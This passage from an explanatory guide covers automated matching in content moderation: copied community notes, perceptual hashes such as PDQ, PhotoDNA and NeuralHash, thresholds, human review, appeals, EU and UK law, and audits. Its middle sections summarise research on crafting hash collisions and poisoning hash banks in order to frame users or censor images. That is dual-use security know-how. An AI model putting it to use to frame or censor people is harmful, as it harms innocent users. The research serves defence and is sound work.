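At launch, Twitter warned that its matching could miss copies and also produce false matches, Popular Science reported. Later in 2023, ProPublica and the Tow Center studied posts about the war between Israel and Hamas and found debunked images and videos that had a note on one post but not on another. X said it had since improved its matching.

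Neither Meta's rules nor Twitter's warning included a rate of false matches. The available figures mostly measure how many notes there are. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, criticised Meta for announcing 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, which are little evidence of whether the notes work. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of Agence France-Presse had fact-checked since April 2025. Of those posts, 3.0% on Instagram had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without a note include claims that no volunteer ever wrote about, so their share is not a rate of missed matches.

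Outsiders can't easily fill in the missing numbers. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that Meta promised the Oversight Board data "on par" with X's, which the Board took to include the text of every note, its ratings and its status history. By November 2026 Meta was publishing only a page of about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis found a fuller data feed behind the page and used it to collect 6,519 notes in a month. To measure false matches, an auditor would also need a list of the posts to which software had copied each note.

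### An error rate for copied notes

The best published error rate comes from an experiment with text. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) looked for posts on Bluesky to which notes from X would also apply. Software first discarded posts that resembled no note, then picked the three closest notes for each remaining post. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided whether any of them would keep a reader from being misled.

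The researchers checked 186 of the matches by hand and found that the note applied in 135 (72.6%). In a separate test on 906 posts known to deserve a note, the system found 70.1% of them. The experiment excluded claims that depended on pictures or video, so it doesn't show how often the system would copy a note about a doctored photograph to the original.

GPT-5.6 Sol had looked much more accurate in an earlier test with 150 pairs in which the note applied and 150 in which it didn't. It accepted 97 of the applicable pairs and only 4 of the others, so 96% of its acceptances were right. But in real traffic, the note doesn't apply to most candidates. If only 30 of the 300 pairs had been applicable, the same error rates would have produced about 19 correct acceptances and 7 wrong ones, or 73% correct. An operator who tests a second check on an even mixture of copies and look-alikes should expect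 a smaller share of its acceptances to be right in use.

Some of the mistakes came from assuming information that the post didn't contain. In one post, a user complained that "that guy" was only sorry because he got caught. The model matched the post to a note about a particular celebrity's apology, although the post didn't identify him.

People also found these decisions difficult. The two researchers who judged the 186 matches initially agreed on only 74.2% of them, and many of their disagreements came from misreading or inattention. Having one reviewer approve each match is therefore weak protection against applying a fake's verdict to the original.

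Arora and colleagues suggest that the model first check whether the post concerns the same person and event as the note, and only then whether the note corrects a claim in the post. Reviewers of doctored photographs could work in the same order, first confirming that both pictures come from the same scene and then looking at the agents' mouths.

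## Guarding against deliberately made false matches

Testing a threshold on ordinary uploads measures only how often pictures match by accident. People can also cause matches on purpose, as researchers have now done with PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

In a *crafted upload*, an attacker alters an innocent picture until it matches one in the bank, then gets other people to share it. Somebody who reposts what looks like a photograph of a kayak could then have their account flagged for abuse imagery. An attacker can also get a *false entry* into the bank, so that authentic material matches it. A campaign's opponents could use one to have its poster removed everywhere without altering any copy of it. An operator has to plan for both attacks because some defences work against only one.

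### How collisions became cheap

In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Facebook researchers Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) altered photographs so that each had exactly the same hash as an unrelated one. Assuming that the attacker knew the whole algorithm, they succeeded on 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on which of nine 256-bit hashes they attacked. Three of the hashes were hand-designed, including pHash, and six used neural networks. Ordinary photographs shared a hash at most 0.2% of the time in the same tests, so a low rate of natural collisions does not show that a matcher can resist an attacker.

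They concluded that a company must keep its algorithm secret to guarantee security. Facebook had published PDQ, a descendant of pHash, the year before.

In August 2021, soon after Apple announced a product that used NeuralHash, a person using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted the algorithm from an iPhone operating system and rebuilt it. Another researcher soon produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that a private second algorithm on its servers would check matches, followed by a person, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a blog post, quotes The Verge as saying that an attacker would still need access to NCMEC's hashes, more than 30 colliding images (since Apple planned to act only after many matches)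 and a way to get them all onto the victim's phone.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) measured how often such an attack works, using a copy of NeuralHash taken from a Mac. They tried to make each of 10,000 ordinary photographs match any of 20,580 pictures of dogs, which stood in for the bank. About 91% of the photographs ended up with the same hash as one of the dogs. Accepting a match with any dog is the right test for framing somebody, because the attacker does not care which banked picture the victim appears to own. Many of the altered photographs had patches of odd colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. The experiment did not include Apple's second algorithm or its reviewers. In a shorter account, *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and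 colleagues (2022) say that they contacted Apple to make sure it knew of the problem.

NeuralHash was never deployed as a scanner, and neural networks were already known to be easy to fool. PhotoDNA and PDQ were harder targets, and platforms were using them on billions of pictures a year. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attacked both, using Facebook's published code for PDQ and a leaked copy of PhotoDNA. They needed to run the software and know the target hash, but they did not need to see the banked picture or understand how PhotoDNA worked.

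The results depend heavily on what counts as a match. Prokos and colleagues accepted PDQ hashes that differed by up to 90 bits, and PhotoDNA hashes whose 144 numbers differed by up to 1,800 in total, because no two of 157 test photographs were that close. The PDQ limit is far too loose. Meta recommends 31 bits, and at 90 bits a typical upload would match one or two unrelated entries in a bank of a million by chance. The PhotoDNA limit is more realistic, though probably somewhat looser than the Euclidean distance of 150 to 175 that Steinebach recommended, because a total difference of 1,800 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of at least 150.

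All 30 PDQ attacks reached the limit in about three hours. Longer runs produced identical hashes, but with so much visual noise that a victim might not want to share the picture. For PhotoDNA, the text of the study reports success on 17 of 30 pairs after about four hours, while a comparison of different settings lists 25 to 27. The hashes of the closest PhotoDNA pair differed by only 342 in total, and that picture was only slightly degraded. Prokos and colleagues judged PDQ somewhat harder to attack, although neither tool was designed to resist attackers. They reported their findings to Facebook and Microsoft and did not publish their attack code.

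Making false matches then became much easier. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, worked out a mathematical description that gave the same output as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. An attacker with this description can make pictures with identical hashes, whereas earlier work on PhotoDNA had produced only close ones. The researchers report success rates at or near 100%, in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. According to the security news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the current version, and the details remain private for safety reasons.

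Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is "unreliable for the detection of illicit content". That conclusion is fair if a platform treats a match as proof, but it seems too strong if a match only flags a picture for a reviewer, since the tool still finds real copies. Several of these studies also found that people can alter a banned picture so that it no longer matches.

None of these sources documents a crafted picture being used against a real person. But in 2020 an attacker's main obstacle was making the collision, and for PhotoDNA that obstacle has almost disappeared. An attacker still needs a banked hash to target and a victim who will share the picture.

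### False entries in a bank

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also described how an attacker could corrupt a bank. The attacker takes a picture that moderators would certainly ban and alters it so that its hash matches an innocent picture. A reviewer sees the banned picture and adds it to the bank, and software then removes the innocent one wherever it appears. Prokos and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to censor a particular image, or to frame a user who they know will send it.

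Extra reviewers do not help here, because three of them could examine the crafted picture independently and correctly agree that it breaks the rules. Keeping the bank secret does not help either, because the attacker needs only the hash of the innocent picture, which anyone with the picture and the hashing software can compute.

Testing new entries on ordinary uploads before they go live can expose some deliberately made false matches, especially if the operator adds well-known authentic pictures to the sample. That would protect a famous news photograph, but not a picture that the attacker releases later, such as a meme made for the purpose.

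People have made false entries in copyright systems without using crafted pictures. Meta's Rights Manager lets people register videos as their own and then finds matching posts. Van der Sar reports in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* that, earlier in 2026, scammers used it to claim other creators' videos and bring copyright strikes against those creators' accounts. TorrentFreak, the news site that publishes Van der Sar's reporting, called the method a "backdating exploit".

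These entries show what can happen when an operator accepts entries from strangers and lets matches count against other users. In such cases, the matcher was right that the registered video and the creator's video were the same, but whoever registered the video had lied about who owned it. Because the entries are ownership claims rather than reviewers' verdicts, they do not show how easily an attacker could deceive a reviewer.

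Scammers file enough false copyright claims to trigger Instagram's automatic penalties for repeated strikes, then demand money to withdraw the claims, as Bradbury (2026) describes in *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment*. The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026) reports ransoms starting at $50, the amount paid by one user with more than 1.5 million followers. Several creators have taken the matter to the Delhi High Court, according to *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) by SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group that some of the victims had asked for help.

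Money is one motive for making false matches, and suppressing speech is another. Trendacosta (2026), in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, describes copyright claims, including those made through YouTube's matching system Content ID, as a shortcut for institutions and public figures who want to remove criticism or parody.

### What each defence leaves open

The table separates the two kinds of false entry because a defence that detects a crafted picture may be useless against a lie about ownership.

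| Defence | Crafted upload | Crafted picture in the bank | False ownership claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret hash list | Helps until a hash leaks | No help | No help |
| Second, independent matcher | Helps | Helps | No help, since the files really match |
| Human review before action | Helps | Helps | Little help, since the file rarely shows who owns it |
| Verified submitters | No help | Little help | Stops impostors |
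| Dated proof of origin | No help | No help | Often exposes the false claim |

If the hash list is secret, an attacker has no banked hash to target. But anyone who has a known illegal picture can compute its hash, as Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* notes, so some hashes will probably get out. Struppek and colleagues similarly point out that a criminal with a large enough collection would have at least some of the pictures in the bank.

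The software is also hard to keep secret. Companies must sign a confidentiality agreement to get PhotoDNA, yet somebody extracted a working copy from forensic software in 2020. A leaked list of hashes could also harm victims of abuse, because Deryck and colleagues were able to recover the rough shapes in a picture from its PhotoDNA hash.

An operator that has kept only the hashes may be unable to switch to another kind of hash after a leak. Young and colleagues suggest a longer, more detailed hash as one way to make attacks harder. But length alone gives little protection. PhotoDNA's hash is four and a half times as long as PDQ's, but PDQ was harder to attack.

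A picture crafted to fool one matcher should not fool a second one that works differently. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that collisions made for a hand-designed hash rarely fooled a neural network, and vice versa, and recommended combining the two. Collisions made for one design fooled similar designs much more often. To catch crafted pictures, Apple (2021) planned to run a second, independent hash on its servers.

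The two matchers have to be independent, in the sense that a false match under one is unlikely to be a false match under the other. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second hash computed from the first. The two hashes would look completely different, but any pictures that shared the first hash would also share the second. An operator can check for this by collecting false matches from one matcher and counting how many also match under the other.

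Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer tested only pictures crafted against a single hash, so their evidence supports adding a second matcher that the attacker cannot study. An attacker with access to both could try to craft pictures that fool both. Requiring both matchers to agree also misses some real copies. If each matcher finds 90% of them, the combined check finds 81% when their misses are independent, and never more than 90%.

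**Verified submitters.** Apple planned to accept a hash only if at least two child-safety organisations working under different governments had submitted it. Apple assumed that error or coercion might produce wrong entries, and this rule would stop one organisation from adding such an entry alone. The rule would be weaker against a crafted illegal picture that circulated widely, because both organisations could find it and submit it honestly. It would also discard every genuine entry that only one organisation had.

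For copyright claims, even a basic identity check would stop some abuse. Van der Sar describes a lawsuit by The Dog Book, a Florida seller of photo books about dog breeds. In October 2026 Meta received and acted on six notices against the company's Instagram posts, and each notice named The Dog Book itself as the rights owner. No court has yet tested the allegations, and these were ordinary notices that did not involve matching. But anyone who could register a video under another person's name could do the same damage through a matching system.

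Verification identifies who is making a claim but doesn't establish that the claim is true. An operator can ban submitters whose claims keep failing, though a determined scammer may return under another company's name.

**Dated proof of origin.** *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that a company started in 2025 claimed the copyright on a musician's five-year-old recording on YouTube. The musician complained of being unable to reach a human. Software could have detected that the recording was older than the company and required a contract before acting on the claim. It should not have rejected the claim automatically, because companies do buy the rights to old recordings.

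The date has to come from somebody other than the claimant. A platform's upload record or a timestamp from an independent service is useful, but either one shows only that the file existed by that date. If a thief posts a stolen video before its creator does, the thief has the earlier upload record, and many creators have no older proof to offer.

### If a person looks at every match

Apple mainly argued that an attacker would gain very little from crafted uploads. Its reviewers would see a small version of each matching picture, recognise that it was not abuse imagery, and neither disable the account nor report its owner. They would judge the picture itself, without comparing it with the one in the bank, so they would also catch matches caused by a false entry there. Educated Guesswork largely agreed, and said that the 2021 collisions did not materially change the situation.

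Human review works well for abuse imagery, because a reviewer can usually see that a picture of a kayak is harmless. An open letter from academics had also warned that people could be framed with crafted pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection disputed the letter, citing more than ten years of experience with image-matching tools, but it was writing in 2023, when a PhotoDNA collision still took hours to produce.

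Speed matters because human review has a limited capacity. Struppek and colleagues warned that attackers could flood reviewers with false alarms. Take the operator from the section on thresholds, whose reviewers can deal with 200 false matches a day, and suppose that an attacker uses one computer:

| Time to make one picture | Pictures made in a day | Days needed to review them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 | 0.03 |
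| 10 minutes | 144 | 0.7 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 7.2 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 43 |

Reviewers would hardly notice an attacker who needs four hours to make each picture. If each picture takes one minute, reviewers need a week to check what the attacker makes in a day, and reports of real abuse wait in the same queue. The attacker would also need enough accounts to post the pictures. The operator could clear repeated copies of one picture with a single decision, but an attacker who can make a new picture every minute doesn't need to repeat any.

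A second matcher is therefore most useful before the reviewers, where Apple put it. If it rejected 99% of the crafted pictures, the 1,440 would fall to about 14.

In encrypted messaging, review can cause harm. Some proposals would have a user's phone check pictures and send any match to the provider. An attacker who can trigger matches could then expose private messages, and even a reviewer who correctly dismisses the match has already seen the picture. Prokos and colleagues add that the reviewer may not be trustworthy, and cite the prosecution of Twitter employees accused of spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

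The argument also fails when a platform acts first and reviews later. The content then stays down, or the account stays suspended, until a reviewer reaches the case, and an attacker can prolong that wait by flooding the review queue. Some penalties also remain after the mistake is found. According to Prokos and colleagues, providers often ban users they have reported for abuse imagery, even when police decide that the match was false.

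An attacker may only need content to be removed briefly. In messages that The Dog Book filed with its lawsuit, the man who claimed responsibility for the strikes said a client was paying him $1,000 to get the company's pages banned. He offered to withdraw the strikes if the company took the pages down itself for 30 hours, long enough for him to collect the money.

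## Deciding what a match may trigger

A false match does harm only when software acts on it. Operators can't prevent every false match, but they can limit the damage by choosing what a match may trigger.

### Seven possible actions

| Action | What an innocent user loses | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queue for review | Nothing, unless the content was private | Yes, but a stranger has seen the content |
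| Label | Some readers' trust | Partly, since early readers may never learn of the correction |
| Reduce reach | Readers, often without knowing it | Only for future readers |
| Hold the upload | Time | Yes, unless the post was urgent |
| Remove | The post and the discussion under it | Usually, if the platform kept a copy |
| Suspend the account | Contacts, messages and sometimes income | Partly |
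| Report to police | Privacy, and possibly reputation or liberty | No |

The order is approximate. Holding a warning about tonight's flood until tomorrow is as bad as removing it. A user who never notices that a post's reach was reduced won't appeal, even though the reduction seems milder than removal.

One action can also lead to another. If a removal counts as a strike and three strikes suspend an account, three false matches can get an account suspended even though no rule allows software to suspend one for a match. The operator should trace what each action sets off before deciding how severe it is.

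### Weighing the expected harm

Suppose a share *q* of matches are false. An action brings a benefit *B* when the match is correct and does harm *H* when it is false, so on average it does more good than harm when

**q < B ÷ (B + H)**

*B* and *H* should measure what each action adds to the milder one before it. Once software has held a terrorist video, for example, the video can't spread. Suspending the account adds only the benefit of stopping the user's next posts, but it adds a great deal of harm if the user is innocent. Here are some invented values, in arbitrary units:

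| Step | Extra benefit if the match is correct | Extra harm if it is false | Largest acceptable share of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the upload | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Remove it permanently | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Suspend the account | 20 | 500 | 3.8% |
| Report to police | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

If 12% of matches are false, software may hold and remove posts but not suspend accounts. At 2%, it may also suspend accounts but not report them. If a reviewer then checks the matches, confirming every correct one and dismissing 95% of the false ones, about 0.1% of the confirmed matches are false, which is low enough for a report.

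People will disagree about the values, and that can change the answer. Somebody who puts the harm of a wrongful suspension at 100 instead of 500 would accept up to 17% false matches, so they would let software suspend accounts when 12% of matches are false. If the values are written down, people can at least see what they disagree about.

A more basic objection is that a sum like this can justify ruining one innocent person if enough other people benefit. The human-rights standard the Oversight Board applied to the Colombian cartoon is stricter, because it also rules out an action if a milder one would have been enough. For most matches, holding the upload until someone has reviewed it passes both tests.

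### The Discord bans

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, had a rule of this kind. Its software compares uploads with known harmful material. After a match, it was supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee had reviewed the content.

From May 2026, a bug at Discord banned people instead. Reviewers looked at the pictures and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the bans from being lifted. Discord explained this in July, in statements quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). The harmless pictures included chessboards, spreadsheets and game images, according to the AI Incident Database. Dellinger writes that one user reported being permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

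Discord published two counts of bans over harmless images, both above 8,000. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, its chief technology officer, reported about 200 bans over grid-like images on the first weekend of July and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images, for a total of about 8,200. The company's support account reported around 8,200 up to the week before, plus the 200 from the weekend, for a total of about 8,400. Vishnevskiy may have rounded 8,200 down to 8,000, or the support account may have counted the weekend twice.

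On both counts, grids account for only about 2% of the bans, although most of the publicity was about chessboards. A grid's fingerprint lacks useful detail, which may help explain those 200 matches, but not necessarily the other 8,000.

Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a community note on the company's post disputed this. Neither the note nor Discord's assurance is conclusive, because some people who were still banned may have lost their accounts for other reasons, and Discord's records had already been wrong about which accounts were allowed to use the service.

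Discord expected some false matches, and its reviewers apparently recognised the ones in this incident. The serious harm occurred because software applied the wrong penalty and ignored the reviewers' decisions. A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of victims, but hiring more reviewers would not have helped them.

Suppose a review took a day and the average ban lasted 30 days. The bug then deprived 8,400 accounts of a total of 252,000 days of access to Discord, whereas the intended pause would have blocked only their uploads, for a total of 8,400 days.

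The bans also continued for weeks before the company acknowledged them. Even if they began on 1 May, the bug banned about 125 accounts a day on average before that weekend. The weekend's 200 bans were therefore no faster than usual, and an alarm for sudden rises in bans would have missed the problem. The weekend's bans probably attracted attention because the victims could see that they had all posted grids.

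Two simple precautions would have helped. A temporary restriction on an account should end automatically unless a reviewer extends it, while the matched picture stays blocked. The operator should also search daily for accounts that reviewers have cleared but software still restricts. Any account the search finds is an error that somebody can fix the same day.

### Apple's rule of 30 matches

Discord's software acted against an account after a single match. Apple's abandoned plan for iCloud Photos required about 30 before anyone at the company could look at a user's pictures. It was designed to work as follows:

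1. The phone compares each photo with an encrypted list of hashes as it uploads the photo. It attaches an encrypted "voucher" that holds the result, the photo's hash and a small version of the picture. Neither the phone nor Apple can read the result yet.
2. Each matching photo gives Apple one share of a key. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) illustrates the method with a secret split into a thousand shares, any ten of which recover it, while nine reveal nothing.
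3. The phone also sends some fake matches, so that Apple can't count the real ones on accounts that have only a few.
4. Once an account has enough real matches, Apple can open the vouchers for the matching photos and no others. A second hash checks them, and then reviewers do.
5. If the reviewers confirm abuse imagery, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, and the user can appeal. Otherwise they pass the case to engineers.

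The rule protects people from isolated errors. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment Apple published, Forsyth (2021) stressed that a single false match would not cause an alert.

The threshold also lets some guilty people go undetected, since somebody with 20 known abuse pictures would never reach 30 matches. Forsyth, a professor of computer vision, described the rate of missed matches as moderate, but expected the system to catch almost anyone who tried to store many such pictures. A threshold makes sense for exposing someone's private photos or closing their account, but a public platform has no reason to wait for 30 matches before it blocks one known abuse picture.

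### How 30 matches become one in a trillion

Apple promised to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. To set the number of matches needed to flag an account, it assumed that one photo in a million would match falsely, a more cautious figure than the 3 in 100 million it had measured. Apple called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

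Take a library of 20,000 photos. At one in a million, the average number of false matches is 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.02. If the photos match independently and the average *m* is small, the chance of *k* false matches is about

**mᵏ ÷ k!**

where *k!* means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *k*. For 30 matches, 0.02³⁰ is about 10⁻⁵¹ and 30! is about 2.7 × 10³², so the chance is about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴.

That is far below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Apple says it allowed for a library larger than any real one. With a more exact version of the formula, 30 matches would keep the risk below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos.

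Before Apple published these numbers, the Canadian non-profit Open Privacy tried to estimate them in *Obfuscated Apples*. It guessed that the rule required ten matches and that Apple had tuned it for someone who takes three or four photos a day. Under those assumptions, Apple could meet its one-in-a-trillion promise even if one photo in 2,858 matched falsely. A new parent who took 50 photos a day would then have a 6% chance each year of exceeding ten false matches.

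Apple's rate of one false match per million photos was low enough to meet that objection, which is a good one against any rule designed around the average user. The parent's 18,250 photos a year would produce only 0.018 false matches on average.

Open Privacy later made a criticism that is harder to dismiss. It pointed out that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed, and that the false-match rate might differ between kinds of image. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found natural collisions among portraits but not among pictures without people, which supports the second point. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images and found no false matches, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-match rate of six in a million.

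For a library of 20,000 photos, though, the error rate could have been almost 300 times higher than Apple assumed, and Apple would still have met its promised target. The calculation depends much more on whether each photo matches independently of the others.

### When photos match together

People often hold down the shutter button and take dozens of nearly identical pictures. If one of them falsely matches an entry in the bank, the others may well match it too.

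Suppose that 4,000 of the 20,000 photos belong to 100 bursts of 40, and that the photos in each burst either all match or all fail to match. Each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so the chance that at least one burst falsely matches is about one in 10,000. One such burst produces 40 false matches, enough to flag the account.

| How the photos in a burst behave | Chance of at least 30 false matches |
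|---|---|
| Every photo matches independently | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| All 40 match together | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Only 20 of the 40 match together | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All 40 match together, but a burst counts as one match | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

In the third row, two bursts have to match by chance before the account reaches 30. NeuralHash may behave more like this, since it often fails to match slightly different pictures. Even so, 5 × 10⁻⁹ is about 5,000 times Apple's target.

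These figures are for a system that only counts matching photos, and Apple's may have done more. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the cryptography. Each photo gets an identifier that counts only once, even if the same photo arrives from both a phone and a tablet. But if a user copies one picture onto two devices separately, the copies get different identifiers and count twice. The same could happen with near-duplicates. The paper states that a mechanism outside the cryptographic protocol deals with this, but doesn't describe it.

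The one-in-10,000 figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Apple would have flagged innocent people. The risk would have stayed negligible if the mechanism merged whole bursts, but some would have remained if it merged only exact copies. In either case, the reviewers would probably have seen 40 pictures of the same birthday cake and closed the case, so the harm would have been a loss of privacy. The second hash, which Educated Guesswork interpreted as a way to keep false matches from human reviewers, might have stopped the pictures before the reviewers saw them.

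An operator who wants a rule like Apple's should count how many different bank entries an account has matched, because 40 matches to one entry may come from a single mistake, while matches to 30 unrelated entries are much harder to explain by chance. The operator should also test the rule on whole accounts, because photos can match in groups, which a test on separately chosen photos would miss.

### What a reviewer adds

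Apple and Discord both planned for a person to check matches before severe actions. How useful that check is depends on how much time reviewers have and whether they form their own opinion.

Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 matches a day, of which 200 are false. Reviewing them all takes 167 hours at a minute each, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. It takes less than two shifts at five seconds each, which is roughly the pace of the NCMEC audit. Five seconds is enough to see that a chessboard isn't abuse imagery, but probably not to notice a changed expression.

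Reviewers also tend to agree with the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
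| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If moderators followed false matches as often as the very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, they would approve about 109 of the 200. They would approve about 160 at the inexperienced radiologists' rate.

Those numbers are too pessimistic for most abuse imagery, which is much easier to judge than a mammogram. They are more relevant to near-duplicates, doctored photographs and images of teenagers whose age is unclear. Seeing one another's votes influenced the Dutch police reviewers in a similar way.

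Some inattention is also likely because, when 98% of matches are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The operator can detect inattention by adding known false matches to the queue and counting how many each reviewer rejects.

The operator's wording of the question also affects the reviewer's answer. Asking "Confirm this match?" encourages the reviewer to say yes, whereas a reviewer can answer "Does this picture show child abuse?", the question for Apple's reviewers, without trusting the hash. For a fact-check, the reviewer could describe the upload before seeing the banked picture and its verdict.

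Review also takes time, causes distress and reduces privacy, so an operator can focus it where it prevents the most harm by having a person check every suspension and police report, but only a random sample of labels.

### Appeals that reach the same software

An appeal gives the user a second chance only if it considers something the first decision did not. Software that compares the same picture with the same bank at the same threshold will find the same match, so its reply, though it may come within seconds, adds no new evidence.

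A different matcher is somewhat better, and can quickly restore a post if it finds no match. But it can't correct a wrong source verdict, because a picture added to the bank by mistake still matches its copies. A person who looks at the post can correct both false matches and wrong source verdicts, if they are allowed to overrule the bank. When the Colombian user appealed, Meta made a new decision, but only replaced one wrong reason for the removal with another.

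Suspended users particularly need a way to reach a person. Instagram and Facebook users reported waves of unjustified bans in 2025, and many blamed AI moderation, as Dellinger notes. Nobody has shown that matching caused the bans. Whatever the cause, a suspended user needs an appeal form that works without logging in and a reviewer who can see what prompted the ban.

The operator should also decide what happens during the appeal. A label can reasonably stay up for a day or two, but if a suspension rests on one unreviewed match, it makes more sense to restore the account and keep only the picture blocked.

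### What UK and EU rules require

Neither the UK's nor the EU's main online-safety law requires a person to check every match before software acts. Both give more protection afterwards.

In the UK, Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content recommends that certain services, mainly large or high-risk ones, use perceptual hashing to find child sexual abuse material. Under the code, moderators should review an appropriate proportion of the matches. They should review more if the matcher is less accurate, and prioritise the matches most likely to be false. Providers should also try to limit how much abuse imagery moderators have to see.

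Under the code, larger or riskier services should also consider how severe the action was and how often the technology produces false matches when they decide which appeals to hear first. After a successful appeal, a provider should restore the user's position and do what it can to stop software from removing the same content again, which often means adding the item to an ignore list. A provider that follows the code counts as complying with the relevant duties in the Online Safety Act, though providers may choose other methods.

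Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account must normally give the user its reasons and state whether it used automated means. The user can then appeal against a loss of reach they would otherwise never have noticed.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, although small companies are generally exempt. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and a platform may not decide them solely by automated means. A platform that only sends an appeal back through the matcher would break this rule. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per complaint, so an employee who spends five seconds approving each of the software's answers might satisfy the wording without giving the user much of a second opinion. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its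 decision doesn't bind the platform.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must consider how many such items the user posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. A single match gives almost no evidence about any of these factors except seriousness. Platforms can also suspend users for breaking the platform's own rules, but Article 14 requires them to do so proportionately.

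Article 20 also requires a platform to reverse a decision without undue delay when a complaint shows that it was wrong. That duty matters in a case like Discord's, where a correct human decision never reached the software that controlled the account.

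## Finding wrong verdicts after they have spread and undoing them

Appeals reveal some wrong verdicts, but an operator also has to check decisions that nobody appealed to learn how many others there are. After finding a wrong verdict, it has to trace every copy, every penalty those copies caused and, if it shares its bank, every company that received the entry.

### Why appeals undercount mistakes

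Many people wouldn't bother to appeal over an old post that hardly anyone had seen, such as the comment with the cartoon of the Colombian police. Others have left the platform, don't know how to appeal, or expect to lose.

Meta says that since late 2024, a user who breaks one of its less serious rules for the first time gets a warning instead of a strike, and can remove the warning by completing a lesson about the rule. A user who did nothing wrong may choose the lesson because it is easier than an appeal, and Meta would then never learn of its mistake.

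An appeal doesn't always lead to a review, either. Meta ranks appeals by factors such as the severity of the penalty and the likelihood that the removal was wrong. The Oversight Board asked Meta to change how it ranks appeals and chooses which to close automatically, and to give weight to the sensitivity of a post's topic. Meta decided against considering topic sensitivity, and keeps its formula secret so that people can't exploit it. If a platform counts the appeals it closed automatically as unsuccessful, its decisions will look more accurate than they are.

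Appeals are a particularly poor guide to how many people a mistake affected. Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon. That would mean software removed it about 2,150 times if one in ten affected users appealed, or about 215,000 times if only one in a thousand did. Meta kept the Oversight Board from publishing the actual number of removals, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

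Appeal results are better evidence about a single bank entry than about a platform's overall error rate. All the copies showed the same cartoon, so 210 successes in 215 appeals were strong evidence that the entry was wrong. But if 60% of all appeals on a platform succeed, the share of its removals that were wrong may be lower, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

### How large an audit has to be

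An auditor can avoid these problems by drawing decisions at random and having people judge them again. The rule of dividing 3 by the sample size works here too. If 300 randomly drawn removals contain no mistakes, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because if 1% of all removals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 removals without a mistake.

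An audit that finds a few mistakes is still useful, but the upper limit on the error rate is higher. With one mistake in 300 posts, the limit is about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%.

The auditor should draw posts from the whole period, because 300 removals from one afternoon might mostly be copies of one picture. The people judging the posts should see each one with its caption, but not the original verdict. They will make mistakes too. If they wrongly disagree with 2% of correct removals, they will report about six errors in a sample of 300 that contains none, so a second person should check every disagreement. Someone should also recheck a few of the removals they approved, in case they missed real errors.

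### Sampling both matches and verdicts

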